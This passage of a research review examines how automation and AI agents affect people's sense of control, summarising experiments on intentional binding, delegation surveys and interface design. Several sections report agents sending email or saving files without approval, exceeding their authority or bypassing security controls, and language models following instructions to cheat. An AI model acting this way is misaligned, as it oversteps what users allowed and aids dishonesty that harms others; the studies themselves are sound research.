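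The comparison with full automation is the weakest, because participants pressed nothing and timed a different interval. The other three levels are more informative because participants made the same press and waited for the same message, so only the steps before the press differed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action add to the feeling of controlling its result. However, the estimates differed between levels only at the two longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task, but this is a guess, given 13 people and three trials for each combination of level and delay. The estimates also matter only if binding measures agency, which is disputed.

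The ratings avoid that dispute but have another problem. "Did you cause the manoeuvre?" has a correct answer at each level, so someone who only watched and answered 0 was stating a fact. A larger study, *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), asked about control instead. It had 43 students inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned a little money, but students earned nothing from a balloon that burst. Once inflation began, the computer pumped ten times a second until the student pressed the space bar or the balloon burst. The conditions differed only in how inflation started. Students' average ratings of control over the inflation, out of 7, were 5.12 when they chose both which key to press and when, 4.58 when they chose only when, 4.10 when they pressed a specified key when told to, and 3.77 when they did nothing to start it.

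The students had the same control throughout over when to stop, which was the decision that mattered. Losing the choice of which key to press to begin lowered the rating by half a point, even though that choice had no effect on the balloon. Some of the decline may come from how people use rating scales. The screen announced each trial's type, and Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several conditions tend to rate them differently even when their sense of agency is the same.

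### A cursor with gravity

A machine can also help with a step that the user still performs. In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues asked people to move a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to one of two targets, on the left or the right. A program gave the targets "gravity" by moving the pointer towards the nearest one each time the computer updated the pointer's position. The researchers set the maximum shift per update to 0, 3, 6 or 9 for no, mild, medium or high assistance. Mild and medium assistance worked only while the user was moving the mouse. With high assistance, the pointer travelled quickly to the target once it had left the starting area, even if the user's hand stopped.

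Hitting a target caused a beep, and participants estimated the delay between the hit and the beep. The average errors for the 24 people in the analysis (lower means more binding) were −16.8 milliseconds with no assistance, −16.3 with mild, 9.9 with medium and 4.5 with high. Coyle and colleagues compared only neighbouring levels, and only the difference between mild and medium was significant. They suggest that a computer may be able to help up to a tipping point without reducing the sense of agency.

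The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The overall difference between the four levels was only just significant, and four levels are too few to show whether a drop is sudden or gradual. Oddly, the estimates showed no further loss at the highest level, where the user did least. People's comments suggest they noticed the help even when it was mild, so awareness of help did not by itself reduce binding. Coyle and colleagues did not ask for ratings, so nobody knows whether these users would have said they felt less in control.

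Limerick and colleagues describe a joystick experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people tried to hit a target. When people missed, binding decreased as the computer took over more of the movement. Binding did not follow the same pattern when they hit the target.

### Help that makes people feel more in control

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested whether success could make up for lost control. Seventeen students steered a constantly moving dot, using the left and right keys to turn it towards a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and the longer delays made it hard to steer. On half the trials, the computer carried out every command. On the other half, if the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would turn it away, but it never made a correct turn for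 the student.

At the two longer delays, the computer's help brought the dot to the square sooner, and the students reported more control than when the computer carried out every command. They felt this even though the computer ignored 43.5% of their commands at the 400-millisecond delay and 50.4% at 700 milliseconds. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond. At the shortest delay, the computer ignored 31.5% of commands, and the help improved neither speed nor the feeling of control.

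Wen and colleagues attribute the result to what they call goal-directed inference, in which people who reach their goal infer that they must have been in control. In their statistical model, the help affected ratings only through better performance. The model cannot prove that performance influenced ratings rather than the reverse, because both were outcomes of the experiment. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, by Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), provides more direct evidence. People steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and the trial counted as a success only if the target was white when the dot arrived. Steering was therefore almost identical in successful and failed trials, but people still reported more control after successes.

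The effect can occur even when people know about the help. According to Wen, Kuroki and Asama's review, another group replicated the dot game result with participants who knew they were being helped. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes earlier work by Metcalfe and Greene in which people's judgements of agency followed performance even when they knew that outside factors were largely responsible for it.

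Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help becomes too much. They ran two experiments, each with 30 people, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The researchers defined the level of automation by how much of the tracking error the computer removed:

error on screen = (1 − level of automation) × user's own error

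If the user's own movements would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, it appeared 67 pixels away at 33% automation and 10 pixels away at 90%. At 100%, it stayed on the centre whatever the user did. Negative levels increased the distance. The researchers didn't tell participants about the automation. They hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so that people wouldn't see it move before they did. They also hid it whenever someone stopped moving it for more than a second.

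Ueda and colleagues conclude that perceived control rose with automation and began to decline only above 90%. However, compared with ratings when the computer gave no help, ratings of control were significantly higher only at 33% automation. They did not differ significantly at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and they were lower at 95% and 100%. Ratings of performance were higher at every level of help and generally continued to rise as help increased. In this experiment, people could lose most of their influence over a cursor without feeling less in control, but they felt more in control only when the help was modest.

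Ueda and colleagues think people compared the cursor with where they expected their own movements to put it. With strong help, people's own tracking drifted further from the bar, so the cursor's tracking looked too good to be their work. An analysis after the experiment found lower ratings of control when the gap between a person's own tracking and the displayed cursor was larger, which supports this explanation.

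### Success and contribution

These results are consistent if people infer control partly from success and partly from their own contribution. Help usually makes success more likely but reduces the user's contribution. While users are still acting continuously towards the goal, they can attribute the better result to their own efforts and may feel more in control. Once the result no longer seems to depend on what they do, they feel less in control, however good the result is. This is a form of cue integration, a connection that both Wen and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues make. According to that theory, success should count for more when a delay or a hidden cursor makes the link between action and effect unreliable.

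Two experiments come close to varying one factor at a time. Oishi and colleagues changed the success of almost identical actions, and ratings rose with success. Chen and Zhang changed how much people contributed to starting the inflation without significantly changing how many balloons burst, and ratings fell as people contributed less. In another experiment, they kept the students' contribution the same and added a warning that flashed when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warning appeared on 80%, 50% or 20% of trials, and the 51 participants knew which to expect. Average ratings of control were 3.91, 3.72 and 3.46. More reliable warnings also let people pump for longer without bursting more balloons. Chen and Zhang note that an earlier study by Vantrepotte and colleagues found the opposite, that operators felt more agency when the system was less reliable. That system's errors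 were false alarms rather than missed warnings.

The dot game shows that neither seeing the dot respond nor reaching the square is enough alone to make people feel in control. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, students performed as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, or better, but they felt less in control. On this account, their ratings should also have fallen at the shortest delay, where they lost almost a third of their commands without becoming more successful. The ratings did not fall, so the contribution that matters must be the one people perceive.

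Ueda's results fit both parts of the account. Strong obstruction made tracking look worse and lowered ratings of control, while modest help raised them. Above 90%, participants' shrinking contribution lowered the ratings more than the continuing improvement in performance raised them.

Berberian's experiment is a weaker test of the account. Participants contributed less at each higher level of automation, so their ratings should have fallen unless automation made them much more successful, and the paper does not report how often they resolved the conflict. They also acted in separate steps and had no continuous movement to credit for a good result. A theory in which only contribution mattered would explain these findings equally well.

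Coyle's pointing task was easy, so gravity could do little to improve users' success and should mainly have reduced their contribution. That fits the drop between mild and medium assistance, but it doesn't explain why there was no further drop when the pointer began to travel by itself. Interval estimates may be a poor way to detect whether people infer control from success, since participants estimated the time between a hit and a beep rather than judging whether the hit was theirs.

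Two experiments on robotic assistance show that continuous action and better performance do not always preserve people's sense of agency. When Collier and colleagues gave the robot arm a larger share of the steering, its path to the object became shorter, but people reported less agency, even though they pushed the joystick throughout. Across trials, agency ratings were higher when the path was longer (r = 0.52). Giving the robot a smaller share of the steering produced both the longer paths and the higher ratings, so the correlation doesn't mean that clumsiness makes people feel in control.

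In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) tested 20 people without limb differences, who closed a virtual gripper by moving one shoulder. When an object began to slip, the robot tightened the gripper after a delay of between 0 and 600 milliseconds. Help within 500 milliseconds reduced the slip by between 2.5 and 25 centimetres on average, and earlier help stopped the object faster. People felt less agency with help than without it at every delay. The loss was smallest on average when the robot acted 400 or 500 milliseconds after the slip began, close to the participants' median reaction time of 380 milliseconds.

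Davis and colleagues suggest that success added nothing because control was already clear without help. A cable connected the gripper to the user's shoulder, so people could feel what they were doing and when the robot was assisting. The same explanation may apply to Collier's robot arm, which visibly deviated from the direction of the user's push. In Ueda's task, by contrast, users never saw where their own movements would have put the cursor.

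Driving studies suggest that the sense of control also depends on whether the machine is doing what the driver wants at that moment. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) put 19 drivers in a simulator where another car cut in and slowed abruptly. On half the trials, automatic braking began 100 milliseconds later, whereas a person needs about 700 milliseconds to reach the brake. The drivers did not know about the system and were trying to brake too. With the assistance, they kept a steadier speed afterwards and rated their driving more highly, but their ratings of control did not change significantly. A review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama describes an earlier simulator study in which steering help acted only when the car was leaving the road. It lowered the sense of agency, probably because drivers could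 easily tell when the system had overruled them. The review also reports that operators of a remote-controlled construction machine kept a strong sense of agency when the system blended their own path with an ideal one, but lost much of it when the system steered towards the goal instead.

The account that help increases perceived control as long as the user keeps acting is therefore too broad. An increase is most likely when the task is hard to control without help, the user can see that the result has improved, and the machine's actions don't noticeably conflict with her own. If she already has clear control, help is more likely to leave the feeling unchanged or reduce it. These conditions come largely from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. They also make the account flexible enough to explain almost any result afterwards, because it doesn't specify in advance how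 much weight to give success and the user's contribution. A stricter test would vary success and contribution independently in the same task, at several levels of difficulty, and predict where ratings of control should change direction.

### From autopilots to AI agents

The machines in these experiments were devices such as autopilots, pointing aids, automatic brakes and a robot arm, not AI agents. They helped with a movement or a single manoeuvre, usually for a few seconds, and the person and the machine had the same simple goal.

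The steps before the final press probably matter with AI agents too. An agent that plans a week of changes and waits for the user to click "approve" resembles Berberian's third level, where the computer chose and set the heading and the person pressed the button. Nothing happened without that press, but people felt they had caused less than when they had chosen the heading themselves. The user of a scheduling agent may likewise feel more in control if she helps choose the new times than if she only approves them, even though she could block every change in either case.

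People may also infer control from success when they use an agent, but the conditions are different. The account predicts that a user who types one request and waits will feel less in control than if she had moved the meetings herself, even if the new week is excellent, because she isn't acting continuously. If she keeps sending corrections and the calendar keeps improving, her situation is closer to that of the students steering the dot. She could then take credit for the improvement and overlook a correction the agent ignored. She might be less likely to overlook it than the students were, because she can reread a written request and compare it with the calendar. But if she relies on the agent's summary, she will be inferring control from a success she hasn't seen, whereas the students watched the dot reach the square.

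Ueda's figure of 90% does not apply to a task like rescheduling forty meetings, because it is a share of a tracking error and rescheduling has no equivalent. An agent that moves thirty-six of the meetings and leaves four to the user hasn't reduced the user's error by 90%, and one of the thirty-six may matter more to her than all the others. Ueda and colleagues also doubt that the figure applies to other tools. They expect people to tolerate more automation when a machine responds slowly and unpredictably, as a tanker does, because the mismatch between action and effect is then harder to detect. They hope that leaving operators a small share of the work could prevent the out-of-the-loop problem, but their experiment measured only how people felt, not whether they could take over.

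## What people feel when they give an instruction and the machine acts

Giving an AI agent an instruction is more like giving an order than moving a cursor. Psychologists first studied orders between people, and researchers later adapted one of those experiments by replacing the subordinate with a computer.

### Orders between people

In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) tested people in pairs, one as leader and one as follower. The leader pressed a key when she chose, a tone sounded 100 to 600 milliseconds later, and the follower pressed a second key as soon as possible after it. One of them then estimated either the time from the leader's press to the tone or the time from the tone to the follower's press. Everyone took both roles, and Pfister and colleagues looked for binding by comparing leaders' estimates with followers'.

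In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both intervals. In the second, with 24 people, the follower's press also produced a tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates for the follower's response, but leaders and followers did not differ in their estimates of the time between the follower's press and the final tone. Pfister and colleagues conclude that a leader feels agency for what the follower does, but they found no sign that this feeling extends to the result of the follower's act.

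The evidence is fairly weak because the differences were small and most single-interval comparisons reached significance only because the tests were one-tailed. In the first experiment's raw data, people underestimated the intervals substantially except when followers judged their own response time. The gap between the roles may therefore come from followers being busy reacting rather than from leaders feeling in charge. Pfister and colleagues also suggest that the final tone may have come too late, or after too many other events, for the leader to show binding.

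In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), women in groups of three took turns as commander, subordinate and "victim". The subordinate pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock. In one condition, the subordinate chose the key and earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the commander chose the key and told the subordinate to press it, and both earned the five cents. A tone followed every key press, and the commander and subordinate each estimated the delay between the press and the tone.

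The analysis included 35 people. As subordinates, they estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. As commanders, they estimated it at 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. A Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference between the two commander conditions. By this measure, giving orders produced no more sense of agency than watching.

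In their ratings, however, commanders felt 81.5% responsible on average, close to the 89% they reported when they both chose and pressed the key. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders knew they *should* feel responsible and answered accordingly. But the commanders may have been right to feel responsible, since their orders determined whether the victim received a shock.

A second experiment supports this reading. Commanders pressed a key to display an order on the subordinate's screen, and they felt more responsible the more influence they had. They rated themselves 90% responsible when the subordinate had to obey, 64% when the order on the screen was random, and 42% when the subordinate could disobey. Their time estimates did not differ between these conditions. However, commanders were judging the delay from their own key press to the tone, which included the subordinate's reaction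 time, so their intervals were longer and more variable than those the subordinates judged.

### When the partner is a computer

Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall compared human and computer partners in 2011. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (2017) describes their experiments with pairs of people. Both partners pressed a space bar, and the first press triggered a tone 200 milliseconds later. Both showed binding, but only the one who pressed first reported being responsible for the tone.

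In another experiment, participants worked with a hidden partner, either a person or a computer, and learned on each trial who had caused the tone. According to Limerick and colleagues, participants with a human partner showed binding whether they or their partner had caused the tone. With a computer partner, they showed none, even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves.

Obhi and Hall proposed that two people acting together form a shared "we" identity, but that a person and a computer do not. *Sense of agency in joint action*, a critical review from 2024, objects that binding for a partner's action could equally reflect separate feelings of agency for oneself and for the partner. The contrast between human and computer partners may not be reliable either. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, a 2026 study of human-human and human-computer pairs, found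 no compelling evidence of ordinary binding when it compared each person's results across conditions. In human pairs, people who agreed that they had intentionally pressed the button gave shorter time estimates than people who disagreed. The study did not find this link between binding and reported agency when the partner was a computer.

In Obhi and Hall's task, either the person or the computer could be credited with causing a single tone. But when someone uses an AI agent, it is clear that the user gave the instruction and the agent carried it out.

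### Instructing a computer

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online studies that tested this relationship with a computer in place of Pfister's follower. In the first, a key press caused a beep. The computer then said "up", "down", "left" or "right" in a synthetic voice, and a square moved in that direction. For a *specific* command, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice named the same direction. For a *general* command, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random.

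After each trial, participants estimated one of three intervals: from key press to beep, from beep to voice, or from voice to movement. The analysis included 35 people, who each completed 120 trials. Their estimates were relatively short for the first interval and relatively long for the last. Estimates for the middle interval, which ended with the computer's response, fell between these and showed no clear binding. Whether the command was specific or general made no difference.

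Didion and colleagues thought the beep was an unnatural interruption and the square's movement meaningless, so they turned the second study into a game. A key press now led directly to the computer's voice, and a ghost-like character then moved left or right to win or lose ten points. Participants could choose the direction with an arrow key, or press the space bar and leave it to chance. Among the 47 people analysed, the average error for the interval between key press and voice was −41.9 milliseconds, significantly below zero (p = .006). The average error for the interval between voice and movement was +30.6 milliseconds, not significantly different from zero (p = .059). Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome. As before, the type of command made no difference to the estimates.

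These figures are not simple errors. People's errors depended on how long the interval was, so Didion and colleagues removed that influence with a regression, as Pfister's team had done:

residual error = error in the estimate − error expected for an interval of that length

In an ordinary regression, the residuals average zero across all the trials used to fit it. A residual of −41.9 therefore means that people gave shorter estimates than was typical in this experiment for an interval of that length, not that the interval seemed 41.9 milliseconds shorter than it was. If one of the two intervals has a negative residual, the other will tend to have a positive one. The difference of about 73 milliseconds between them is the more secure finding. Comparing the second residual with zero cannot show whether the character's movement produced less binding or none.

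The difference might also have nothing to do with agency. The first interval began with the participant's own key press and the second with a voice, and Kong and colleagues' experiments suggest that even an unintentional key press can shorten time estimates. Participants also did not estimate the time from the key press to the character's movement, the interval linking their own action to the final outcome.

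Didion and colleagues also asked participants in the second study to rate how much they felt they had caused the character to move, on a scale from 0 to 4. Most gave high ratings after choosing the direction and low ratings after pressing the space bar. Ratings after the space bar were low whether the character won or lost points, so people did not take credit for good luck. The students in the dot-steering experiments did take credit for help they hadn't noticed, but here it was obvious that the computer had chosen. The study doesn't show whether people would accept blame when their own specific command went wrong, because they chose the winning direction on more than 99% of trials.

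Didion and colleagues advise designers against relying on intuitive feelings to get users to take responsibility. They recommend systems that encourage people to reflect on what they are doing, for instance by adding "friction", deliberate obstacles that slow the user down. They did not test any such design. The claim that the intuitive feeling was missing also depends on binding, a disputed measure.

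The ratings don't depend on binding, but they only partly support the advice. Everyone answered the same question, and those who had pressed the space bar thought about it and decided they had not caused the movement. A user who types "Clear my week" and then stops to reflect might reasonably decide that the agent chose to postpone the budget review. Reflection could make her judgement more accurate without making her feel more responsible. Asking her which meeting to postpone would give her a decision to be responsible for. Didion and colleagues warn that the results of a simple game may not apply to personal agents.

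### What people delegate and where they want approval

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person read nine scenarios from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of their answers and none of it in 16%.

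Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted to delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an extra 0.47 points of desired automation. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the same task before or expected it to save them money, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. How much collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they would delegate, so people can want to hand over most of a task and still stay involved.

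Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. In 48% of the 2,156 usable answers, people wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they wanted it to advise or work with them. A quarter of the answers combined the two. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

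Wheeler and colleagues call this preference *bounded autonomy* and treat it as a main finding. Yet people explicitly kept the right to review, approve or make the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers. Others may have wanted that right without mentioning it, since the question did not ask about approval.

People may also give up the final say if they get enough in return. In three experiments reported in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), 841 people chose between an algorithm and a human expert to help with investments or dating. In the first investment experiment, each option promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or made it automatically. Both control and benefits influenced people's choices, and which mattered more depended on the context. Schaap and colleagues found little evidence that people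 reject algorithms by default.

These choices were hypothetical. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed 20 computer science undergraduates using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can work with files and send messages. The students asked it to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. The documents were invented and the email account was set up for testing. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

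Students most wanted the agent to ask before acting when it handled the email, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust was also lowest for the email, averaging 3.10 compared with at least 3.80 for every other task. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without checking with them first, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review because there might have been something to add or leave out.

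Pochampally and colleagues argue that people want approval when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They point to the assignment check, which produced the lowest demand for approval even though they had classed it as high-stakes. However, the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing materials. It didn't submit anything, so the students could check its answer before acting on it. The comparison suggests that people want to be asked before an agent commits them to something. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to others.

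### When an agent goes too far

Pochampally and colleagues use *delegation regret* to mean regret that an agent acted without permission, even though it did the job well. They inferred this regret from students' strong wish to be asked for approval, and from comments that expressed satisfaction with the result but discomfort with how the agent had acted. Students did not rate their regret directly. The email also received the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the discomfort may have been disappointment with the email itself. But students also objected to a surprise in a task that had gone well, with eight commenting that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

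Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for such complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They defined a delegation failure as an agent carrying out a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations, and excluded cases where the agent was unable to do the task. With the help of a language model, they identified 6,623 reported failures and sorted them into 23 categories. In 15.7% of the failures, the agent misjudged the limits of its authority. These included doing work outside the task (7.5%), taking consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking (4.2%), and asking for permission when it should have carried on (1.2%).

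The percentages don't show how often agents exceed their authority, because much of the material came from coding forums, people are more likely to post about striking failures, and they can't report failures they didn't notice. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios illustrating five of the categories. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, these users rated bypassing a security control 4.24 on average and asking an unnecessary question 1.93. The rating for a single unnecessary question may not reflect how annoying repeated ones would be.

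Users expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Those who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who had only imagined it did. This may be partly a selection effect, because people can report experiencing only the failures they noticed. Mittal and colleagues measured expectations and did not test whether users could detect an agent going too far.

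### Vague goals and dishonesty

If people feel less responsible for what a machine does on their instructions, they might use it to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegation makes people more willing to cheat. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three interfaces to instruct a simple program. In the second study, 801 people took part, and those with access to an interface could choose whether to use it. About half did. Among them, honesty was almost the same as in the first study:

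| How the person made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each interface requires people to say. To cheat by writing a rule, someone has to tell the program, for example, to report a six when the die shows a two. With the dial, she can ask for profit without spelling out the false reports, which makes it easier to avoid looking dishonest to herself or others. This does not fully explain why honesty had already fallen by 20 percentage points when people had to spell them out, a drop the researchers had not expected.

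The interfaces also differed in how easily people could be classed as honest. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who set it carelessly would probably be classed as a cheat. The main findings held when the team analysed the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories, but careless settings would have inflated the reports too.

A typed instruction did not have the same effect as the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a chatbot and a human assistant. Participants reported that they had intended about 25% of the instructions to ask for cheating, about the same as with explicit rules, and there was no evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more often than the human. In a fourth study, about declaring income for tax, 695 people intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their earnings and the human to declare 85.0%,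 a small but statistically significant difference. Writing to a machine rather than a person therefore seems to matter less than being able to cheat without explicitly asking for it. A user who tells an agent to "get the best deal" may be closer to someone setting the dial than to someone writing a rule, but Köbis and colleagues did not directly compare vague and precise wording.

The machines also followed dishonest instructions much more often than people did. Human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating in the two tasks, although they earned more by following instructions. The language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, carried out about 60% to 95%. These models usually complied unless the researchers added a specific prohibition.

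Köbis and colleagues did not show that a weaker sense of agency caused the cheating. At the end of the first study, they asked participants how much control they had felt over the reports and the outcome, and how responsible and guilty they felt, but they found no clear interpretation of their measures of moral emotions. The experiments measured what people asked the machine to do, so any loss of felt agency is an inference. One reason to draw that inference is that Didion's participants judged that they had caused less when they left the details to the computer. But the people who set the dial to profit may have known exactly what they were causing and valued being able to deny it.

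Caspar's two experiments give some support to this second explanation. In the first, people ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave when choosing for themselves, 31.6 out of 60 compared with 29.2. In the second, the difference reversed because people choosing for themselves gave more shocks than before, 36.3. Caspar and colleagues suggest that they gave more because the victim could no longer tell whether the commander or the subordinate had made the decision. These people still rated themselves 83% responsible. Researchers could separate felt agency from deniability in delegation to AI by varying whether anyone else can see the instruction, and by asking people how much they feel they are causing the result before they learn what they earned.

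## Which interface choices raise or lower perceived control

The dial in Köbis and colleagues' study made cheating more common. An interface can also change how much control people feel they have, even if the underlying system stays the same. Computer scientists argued about which interfaces would make people feel in control long before people could delegate tasks like clearing a calendar to AI agents.

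### Direct manipulation and software agents

Ben Shneiderman debated this question at two conferences in 1997 with Pattie Maes, who led research on software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory. In the published excerpts, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman defends *direct manipulation*, a term he coined in 1982. In such interfaces, people point at objects on the screen, act in small reversible steps and see each result within about a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or too old, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 dots remained. Shneiderman argued that people who narrow down a set this way feel in control and can therefore take responsibility for their choices.

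Maes replied that people had too many tasks and too much information to do everything by hand. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace where a user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD. The user might set an opening price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months. The agent then negotiated alone, but the minimum price gave the user real control. Maes compared delegation to leaving a car with a mechanic. She didn't mind giving up control over the details if the mechanic did a satisfactory job and saved her time.

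Maes set two conditions for a good agent. Users had to understand what it did and what its limits were, and they "must never feel out of control". She also described the aim as an interface in which the user "feels in control or has control when he or she wants it". Feeling in control and having control are different aims, since a button that does nothing could still make users feel in control.

Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During the debate, a colleague pointed the camera at the stage to take photographs, but it focused on a poster in the background and almost every picture was unusable. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not giving instructions, partly the photographer, and partly the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. The photographer had aimed the camera and taken every picture, but did not know how it set the focus.

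Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman mostly designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for untrained people on the constantly changing web. She also limited her case to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, so it would not cover an agent that emails clients. Shneiderman accepted that clever algorithms could work "below the table" if the part users saw remained predictable. He favoured more automation as long as it preserved people's sense of control and their responsibility. Maes imagined an agent that highlighted promising films inside FilmFinder.

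Eric Horvitz set out principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, using the scheduling system Lookout as an example. Shneiderman has since argued that high automation and high human control can coexist. If they are right, the effect of automation on perceived control should depend partly on how people give instructions, who starts and frames the task, and what people can see and change.

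### Speaking instead of pressing a key

Shneiderman also argued in the debate that speaking a command is more demanding than pointing, because speech uses the short-term memory that people need to solve problems. *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces* (Limerick, Moore and Coyle, 2015) tested whether speech also weakens the sense of agency. Participants watched a Libet clock and either pressed the "enter" key or said "Go", then heard a tone. As in Coyle's experiment with taps on the arm, the researchers calculated binding from 40 trials in each block.

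In the first experiment, with 14 people, total binding averaged 45.6 milliseconds for key presses and 45.9 for voice commands. The voice scores varied much more from person to person, so binding was statistically significant only for key presses. The comparison also had a timing problem, because the effective delay after a spoken command was about 800 milliseconds. The computer played the tone 500 milliseconds after the end of the word, but people perceived themselves as acting when they began to say it, about 300 milliseconds earlier.

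The second experiment counted from the start of the word and shortened the delay to 300 milliseconds. Among the 13 people analysed, binding averaged 94.1 milliseconds for the key and −10.1 for the voice. This time neither result was significant (p = .086 for the key and .711 for the voice).

Limerick and colleagues conclude that people feel significantly less agency with voice commands than with key presses, but they tested whether the scores for each kind of input differed from zero and report no direct test of one against the other. The average scores show no sign of a difference in the first experiment. They differ greatly in the second, but individual scores varied so much that the difference would not have been statistically significant if people's key and voice scores were unrelated. Speech may weaken the feeling of agency, but a larger experiment would be needed to establish this.

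If speech does reduce people's sense of agency, it may be because speaking occupies working memory, as Shneiderman argues. Other research has found that people feel less agency when their working memory is busy. Another plausible reason is that people judge their agency by combining sensory cues, and speaking provides only sound and the feeling of speaking, whereas a key press provides sight, touch, sound and the feeling of movement. Limerick and colleagues suggest adding cues such as vibration, which could make a voice assistant feel more responsive without giving the user any more influence over what it does.

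Saying "Go" is also very different from telling an agent to reschedule a week. Dictating "Clear my week" gives the agent as much freedom as typing it. The practical risk with dictation is that the system misrecognises the command, which the experimenters avoided by making it recognise only one word.

### Who starts

An agent can wait for a request or start on its own. Maes wanted software that took the initiative, and one of her group's agents displayed earlier emails from the sender of the message on the screen. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* uses the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's distinction between the sense of initiating an action and the sense of controlling it as it unfolds. A user who sends a request and then cannot change its course may feel that she initiated the action but not that she controls it. If an agent offers to reschedule a meeting and she then directs every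 step, she may feel in control without feeling that she initiated the change.

Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, predict that people will feel more agency when they start the interaction themselves. They also expect a system-initiated interaction to reduce agency less if users can direct and configure the AI. Their planned experiment would vary both factors over four weeks while people use an AI writing assistant for a business consulting task. That duration would help show whether unrequested suggestions still bother people once they are used to them. Chen and Zhang's balloon game gives some indirect support for the first prediction, because students felt more in control of the inflation when they chose when it began. But the students started the inflation with just a key press, whereas an agent that makes the first suggestion also influences what the user thinks about.

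### Who frames the task

Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, studied an assistant that selected what the user needed to consider. When someone opened an email, a language model picked out every point that needed a reply and turned each into a multiple-choice question. For an email asking an employee to join a committee that managed the company's fixed assets, the system might ask whether the employee was willing to join and whether the annual inventory check would be a problem. It then drafted a reply from the answers.

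Twelve people in Japan each replied to six formal emails by answering an AI's questions, six by writing their own prompts for an AI, and six without AI. When they answered questions, they felt less like the author of their replies and less in control of the content than when they wrote prompts (p < .001 for authorship, p = .006 for control) or worked without AI (p < .001 for both).

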